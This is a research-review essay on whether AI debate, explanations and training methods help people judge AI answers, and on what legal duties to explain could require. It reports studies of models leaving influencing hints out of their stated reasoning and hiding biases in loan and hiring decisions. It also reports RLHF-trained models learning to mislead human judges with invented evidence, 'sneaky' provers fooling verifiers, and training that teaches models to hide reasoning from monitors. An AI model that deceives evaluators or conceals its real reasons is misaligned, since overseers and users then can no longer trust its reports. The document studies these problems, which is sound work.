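A story that nobody has read doesn't provoke strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19 instead. Their 68 judges were equally divided between people with mainstream views of the pandemic and people who were skeptical of them. The judges marked each claim as true or false, then either watched and questioned two copies of GPT-4o debating it or talked to a single copy that argued for one side. The models had reference sources to cite. Finally, the judges answered again and wrote a justification. (Everyone had to write one, so the experiment can't show whether writing it helped.)

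Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Skeptical judges improved with both methods, and debate did not help them significantly more than a single adviser did. Judges with mainstream views improved by 6.9 points with debate but dropped by 7.5 points with a single adviser, often because the adviser persuaded them to give up correct answers.

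Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic flight. They balanced their groups between people who began with a true belief about the general subject and those who began with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim. The judges had no story or verified quotations and had agreed not to look anything up. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate about the claim they were judging. Among the 80 who talked to a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

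The rise of 16 points was significant, but the debate group had started lower and had more room to improve. By the end, 53 of 92 people picked the right one of two answers, which could easily happen by guessing. In one debate, the debater defending the truth pointed out that the Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other denied that supersonic passenger flight had ever worked, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who hasn't heard of the Concorde can't tell from the transcript which debater is making things up.

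| Subject and what judges could see | Without AI arguments | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with the text available (two rounds, written by people) | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Stories, with only arguments and checked quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, with arguments citing sources | 61–63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Scientific developments, with arguments only | 41–51% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

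For the last two rows, the first column gives the judges' accuracy before they saw any arguments.

### Whether opponents expose each other's errors

Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led to a wrong judgment, and their findings support the idea that an opponent reveals what a dishonest adviser hides. In 74% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. The adviser quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote the passages the adviser would have avoided. When judges were wrong after a debate, the most common cause was that the truthful debater had chosen poor quotations.

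Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was more persuasive. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion suggest that training assistants to be convincing is risky, and this result suggests that an equally convincing opponent could reduce that risk.

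But rebuttal may matter less than hearing the other side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which an AI judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither advocate responds to the other. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after reading one case, 62.0% after two separate cases and 65.7% after a debate. On easy questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Adding a second case accounted for most of the improvement on hard questions and nearly all of it on easy ones. Human judges may respond differently, but Parrish's judges didn't benefit from rebuttals.

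The assumption that lies are harder to defend also looks doubtful when readers know little about a subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of their answer, AI models persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. People usually consult an AI when they aren't confident, so we can't rely on them to notice that one side's case in a debate is false unless the debate includes something they can check.

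Khan's judges had verified quotations to rely on, and in a survey during the project, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without a way to verify evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. A lack of such verification could partly explain why accuracy was so much lower in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, though the subjects and the judges were different too.

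### Unsettling people who were right

Debates can make people doubt what they correctly believed, because they present a true answer and a false one as if they were equally respectable. But in the experiments that measured this, debates corrected more people than they misled. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 19 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one after a debate on the same claim, and 4 switched the other way. With a single adviser, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 away from it.

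The margin was narrower for COVID-19 claims. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and corrected a wrong one in about 15.5%. With a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, they abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of sessions.

That comparison overstates the advantage of debate. Rahman and colleagues' results imply that judges with a single adviser were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the correct answer and 37% of the time when it didn't. If people responded in the same way to a better adviser, they would match the 70.1% accuracy from debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 79%. Debate would then make people less accurate than a single adviser would, because in a debate one AI always argues for the false answer, even if the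 AI would rarely have chosen that answer itself.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, too, people were less accurate on average when they read arguments for both sides than when they read a single explanation. It would make sense to use debates only for questions that the AI often gets wrong or where a mistake would do serious harm.

Debate may also help people recognize when they don't know. In both the COVID-19 experiment and the one with hidden stories, judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy after a debate than after a single adviser. When judges only read the debates in Khan and colleagues' experiment, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. By contrast, a single adviser in the experiment by Carro and colleagues raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

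### Time and willingness

Debates take much longer than the other methods. Each COVID-19 session lasted about 11 minutes, whether people watched a debate or talked to one adviser. Participants in Si and colleagues' study typically needed less than three minutes per claim, even when they read the evidence themselves. Few people would read an 11-minute debate to settle an ordinary question, though a doctor or a judge might for an important decision.

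The judges in Khan's experiment didn't seem to mind the format. Of the 16 who answered the survey, 75% found debates easier to judge than single advisers, and 44% would have liked more than three rounds. But they were paid, and Khan and colleagues had chosen them partly for the quality of their written explanations.

Cognitive forcing takes less time, with a 30-second delay in the strictest case, but users might resent spending that time on every question. They could also learn to click through or type any answer to see the AI's, just as many Facebook users stopped responding to the COVID-19 notice after seeing it a few times. Buçinca and colleagues tested their designs in sessions of about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would keep thinking.

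A reader could also spend 11 minutes looking for evidence. Parrish's experiments come closest to testing this, because the judges had the story in front of them. The arguments did not help those judges. Neither experiment on disputed facts gave a comparison group the same amount of time to search the web or read good sources without AI arguments.

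## What a duty to explain could require, and whether stated reasons are the real ones

A law that made AI assistants explain themselves could require process explanations, justifications or both. A process explanation discloses how the assistant actually reached its answer. A justification gives evidence for the answer, however the assistant reached it. A company could fulfil one duty and breach the other. For example, if a hotel paid to have an assistant recommend it, the assistant could justify the recommendation by truthfully citing the hotel's low price and good reviews, but leaving out the payment would breach a duty to explain the process.

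Neither duty would achieve much unless companies could comply and others could tell whether they had. How companies complied would also matter, since the cheapest way may not help readers.

### What the law already requires

European law already gives people some rights to an explanation, but these concern decisions about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

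The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. heise online's *ECJ* reports that customers must be able to tell which of their data the company used and how. According to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company doesn't have to publish its algorithm, but it must explain the procedure and principles it applied in practice. If it objects that these are trade secrets, a court or data protection authority weighs the competing interests.

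This is a duty to explain the process. A plausible reason that played no part in the credit score wouldn't satisfy it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a related right for people who face a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. That seems to require less than a full account of what happened inside the model.

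The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so the right may have little effect before then. The postponement covers AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

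In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a statement of the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit.

All of these rights apply only when somebody has made a decision about a person, so they don't help a reader who asks an assistant when a treaty was signed or whether a drug is safe. The AI Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, do cover assistants. But as the consultancy EY describes them, the rules are about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content, so an assistant could comply without giving evidence for anything it asserts.

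### Whether models mention what influenced them

A duty to explain the process assumes that a model's account of its reasoning is faithful. Many current models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers usually test its faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

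*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method of testing explanations to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an expert's suggested answer could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the method to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Training that rewarded models for results made some of them exploit hints more, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

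Young's own experiment tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all favoring the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, another AI model judged whether the first model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The table shows the results for the five hints that consisted of added text.

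| Hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

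The average was 69.7%, but models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was different, so the increase doesn't show that models have become more faithful.

The low figure for the first hint may also be an underestimate. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and about 3% of answers switched to it. If the same share switched by chance in the runs with the first hint, the hint had no influence in nearly 30% of the 650 cases. The rate for the rest would then be about 50%.

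A bigger problem for any legal standard is that the scores depend on the scoring method. Young tried a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges. The average score rose to 82.6%, and the score for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because the phrase search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, while the first method's single judge looked for reasoning that depended on it. If a law required models to acknowledge hints at least 90% of the time, none of the 12 would pass by the first method and six would pass by the second.

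### What readers of the answer can see

Users often see a model's answer but not its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where models had chosen the answer a hint pointed to. In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the visible answer didn't. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The gap was largest for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning mentioned the hint 93% of the time, while none of its 819 visible answers did.

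Concealment is one possible explanation for this, but there are more ordinary ones. The prompt asked models only to select an answer, so a short reply could leave out the hint along with all other reasoning. The word search was also crude, because it counted words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can easily appear in thousands of words of reasoning for unrelated reasons. A fairer test for a legal duty would be to ask the model to tell the user what had influenced its answer, and then check the reply.

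*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends the models differently, arguing that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. In one experiment, models produced many explanations for the same question. When given a hint from a professor, one small model mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 explanations nearly 90% of the time, though the other two models stayed below 50%. With two other kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly helped. Some omissions therefore seem to be due to chance. But a user normally gets one explanation, and an omission can mislead them whatever its cause.

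### What the explanations still reveal

Tests with planted hints are designed to find failures, so they can't show how informative a typical explanation is. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this by testing whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its judgment. The observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it.

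The score is the fraction of the possible improvement that explanations deliver:

(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 78%, they deliver 8 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 27%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations of itself contain some information that an outsider couldn't supply.

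But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, driving straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The observers were AI models, which may benefit more from explanations than people do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports that people also predicted more accurately with explanations, but the size of the benefit depended on who was predicting and on how the researchers had altered the questions. Explanations also made observers less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer was wrong.

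### When the real reason matters

An argument can be sound even if it isn't what produced the answer. If a model copies the solution to an equation from a leaked answer key and then writes a valid derivation, the derivation still proves the solution. A reader who can follow it doesn't need to know about the leak. Readers also don't need to know how a model arrived at a fact they can look up, such as a treaty's date.

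Young's hints were more dangerous because they favored wrong answers, so any argument for those answers had to contain a mistake. An expert could find the mistake without knowing about the hint. But many of the questions were graduate-level science, where most readers couldn't find it. The less readers can check an argument themselves, the more useful it is for them to learn the real reason for the answer, which here was a remark about a professor.

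Whether stated reasons are the real ones matters most when someone wants to know if a decision was fair. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influence models' decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. They tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. An AI model suggested factors that might matter, such as the applicant's religion, and for each one produced pairs of applications that differed only in that factor. The researchers flagged a factor if it shifted decisions significantly and models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

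Claude Sonnet 4 approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often in a set of 2,500 loan applications. When religion changed the decision, the model's explanation mentioned it only 12.4% of the time. In two applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other. Several models also favored women or people with Black-sounding names for job interviews, typically by 3 to 5 points.

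Each explanation in such a pair could look reasonable on its own. The debts were real, and a loan officer could defend either decision. An applicant who exercised their right to an explanation would receive only one of the two and would have no way to discover the bias, which appears only when someone compares many decisions.

Mayne and colleagues found less reason to suspect hidden prejudice. When models predicted income, changing a person's education or occupation made a badly misleading explanation more likely, while changing their sex, race or age made no difference. They conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts. The two findings are compatible because Arcuschin and colleagues looked for effects of a few percentage points, which Mayne's test wasn't designed to detect.

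### Who could check a process explanation

An ordinary user can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, so outside experts would have to enforce a duty to explain the process. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about their models' reasoning. All three publish something relevant, but none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

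Such a set would need several kinds of test, because reasoning can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then write reasons for it, which researchers can expose by planting hints. Writing out the steps may also help a model compute the answer even though the words don't describe the computation. To detect this, researchers alter the steps and see whether the answer gets worse. The exact choice of words could even carry hidden information, in which case the model should do worse when someone paraphrases its reasoning.

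Outsiders can't run most of these tests without access to the raw reasoning. Companies have some good reasons to withhold it. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access to qualified evaluators instead of the public.

Even accurate disclosure may not change what companies do. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This drew criticism, including from a US senator, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to change its behavior. But this is a single case of voluntary disclosure, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a legal duty with penalties.

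Penalties could make the explanations less truthful, though. Davies and Bearman warn that training a model not to write certain things in its reasoning can teach it to hide them while it behaves as before. A lender penalized whenever its AI cited an applicant's religion could train the model to stop citing religion, which is much easier than making its decisions fair. Regulators would do better to test the decisions directly with paired applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. That method doesn't require access to the model's internals or truthful explanations.

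### What happens when developers train for approval

A duty to justify avoids the problem of faithfulness, because evidence is good or bad regardless of how the model reached its answer. But somebody has to judge whether an assistant's justifications are good enough, and developers will train their models to satisfy that judge. If the judges are users who click thumbs-up, models may learn to write justifications that merely look good.

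Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this risk in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of training a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Asking people to rate every answer would be too expensive, so developers usually train a second model to predict people's ratings.

In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version of the model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote computer programs. The researchers had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they imitated human approval by rewarding programs that passed two very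 simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' work. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each question, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| What the model trained on | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
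|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Simple tests of programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model was trained, people approved more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The middle column is the most informative because it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People accepted many more of these wrong answers afterwards. With the first kind of training, they would have judged these answers more accurately by tossing a coin.

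The judges weren't being lazy, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Wen and colleagues found that before training, the model often invented evidence that was irrelevant or contradicted itself, for instance by first favoring one answer and then the other. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

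In the experiment by Si and colleagues, contradictions were the main clue that helped readers catch ChatGPT's mistakes. Training a model to win people's approval seems to remove the contradictions but leave the mistakes.

These models were small by today's standards, and the programs the students judged came from models trained on a stand-in for human approval. The researchers also trained models on whether answers were correct, and those models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the damage came from what the training rewarded, and a developer with a better way of judging answers could avoid much of it.

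### Training for answers that others can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried rewarding a model for solutions that a weaker model could check. The researchers worked at OpenAI and used school math problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether they were correct. Training went in rounds:

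1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. In its "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier.
3. In its "sneaky" role, the same prover earned rewards for solutions that were incorrect but still convinced the verifier. These became examples for the verifier to learn from in the next round.

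This differs from training for approval because the sneaky role keeps exposing the verifier's weaknesses so that training can fix them. When Kirchner and colleagues removed the pressure for correctness and rewarded a prover only for convincing a verifier a thousandth of its size, the prover's accuracy fell below 20% while the verifier went on accepting its solutions. The prover could still mislead the verifier in this way until the verifier had completed about four rounds of training.

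To test whether people benefited too, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get right answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. When training included rounds of checking, the contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions with each round. By the end, they judged them about as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, although the prover had become much better at math.

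The method therefore preserved people's ability to check a more capable model's work, but didn't make that work easier to check than before. The prover also stayed less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a loss researchers call a "legibility tax". A pilot test suggested that the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, but its design flaws make that finding weak.

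Later work may have found a way to avoid the tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes training one model to solve problems and another to translate the solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The first model can then be trained for correctness alone. Training was stable and accuracy didn't fall. The translated solution is a justification, but it doesn't have to show how the first model reached the answer.

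This is harder to apply to the claims that people ask assistants about. A math problem contains everything needed to check the solution, and the researchers already had the right answers to train on. For a claim about a drug or an election, the checker would need reliable sources. It would also need to detect what the assistant left out, since most of the checkable claims GPT-4o made in favor of conspiracy theories were true.

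### What a duty to justify would have to specify

A law could require a source for every factual claim. Companies could easily comply, and regulators could count the links automatically. But the assistant might attach a loosely related page to each claim, much as many Twitter users asked to comment typed a single word. Regulators would have to audit samples of citations, and could penalize a company whose citations often fail to support its claims. This is more practical than policing process explanations, because an auditor needs only the answers and the sources, which any user can see.

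The duty would also need exceptions. An assistant can't cite a source for a new idea, and a forecast may rest on judgments that no document confirms. If the law demanded evidence for these too, companies would have a reason to stop assistants from answering or to let them cite something irrelevant. A better rule would require an assistant to say when it has no source, which would at least warn readers that they can't check the claim.

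Neither Wen's nor Kirchner's experiment shows how such a duty would affect ordinary users. The participants knew their job was to judge the answers, and the researchers chose the problems. Someone who asks an assistant for help with their own affairs usually wants to get on with those affairs, and may never look at the evidence the law requires the company to provide.
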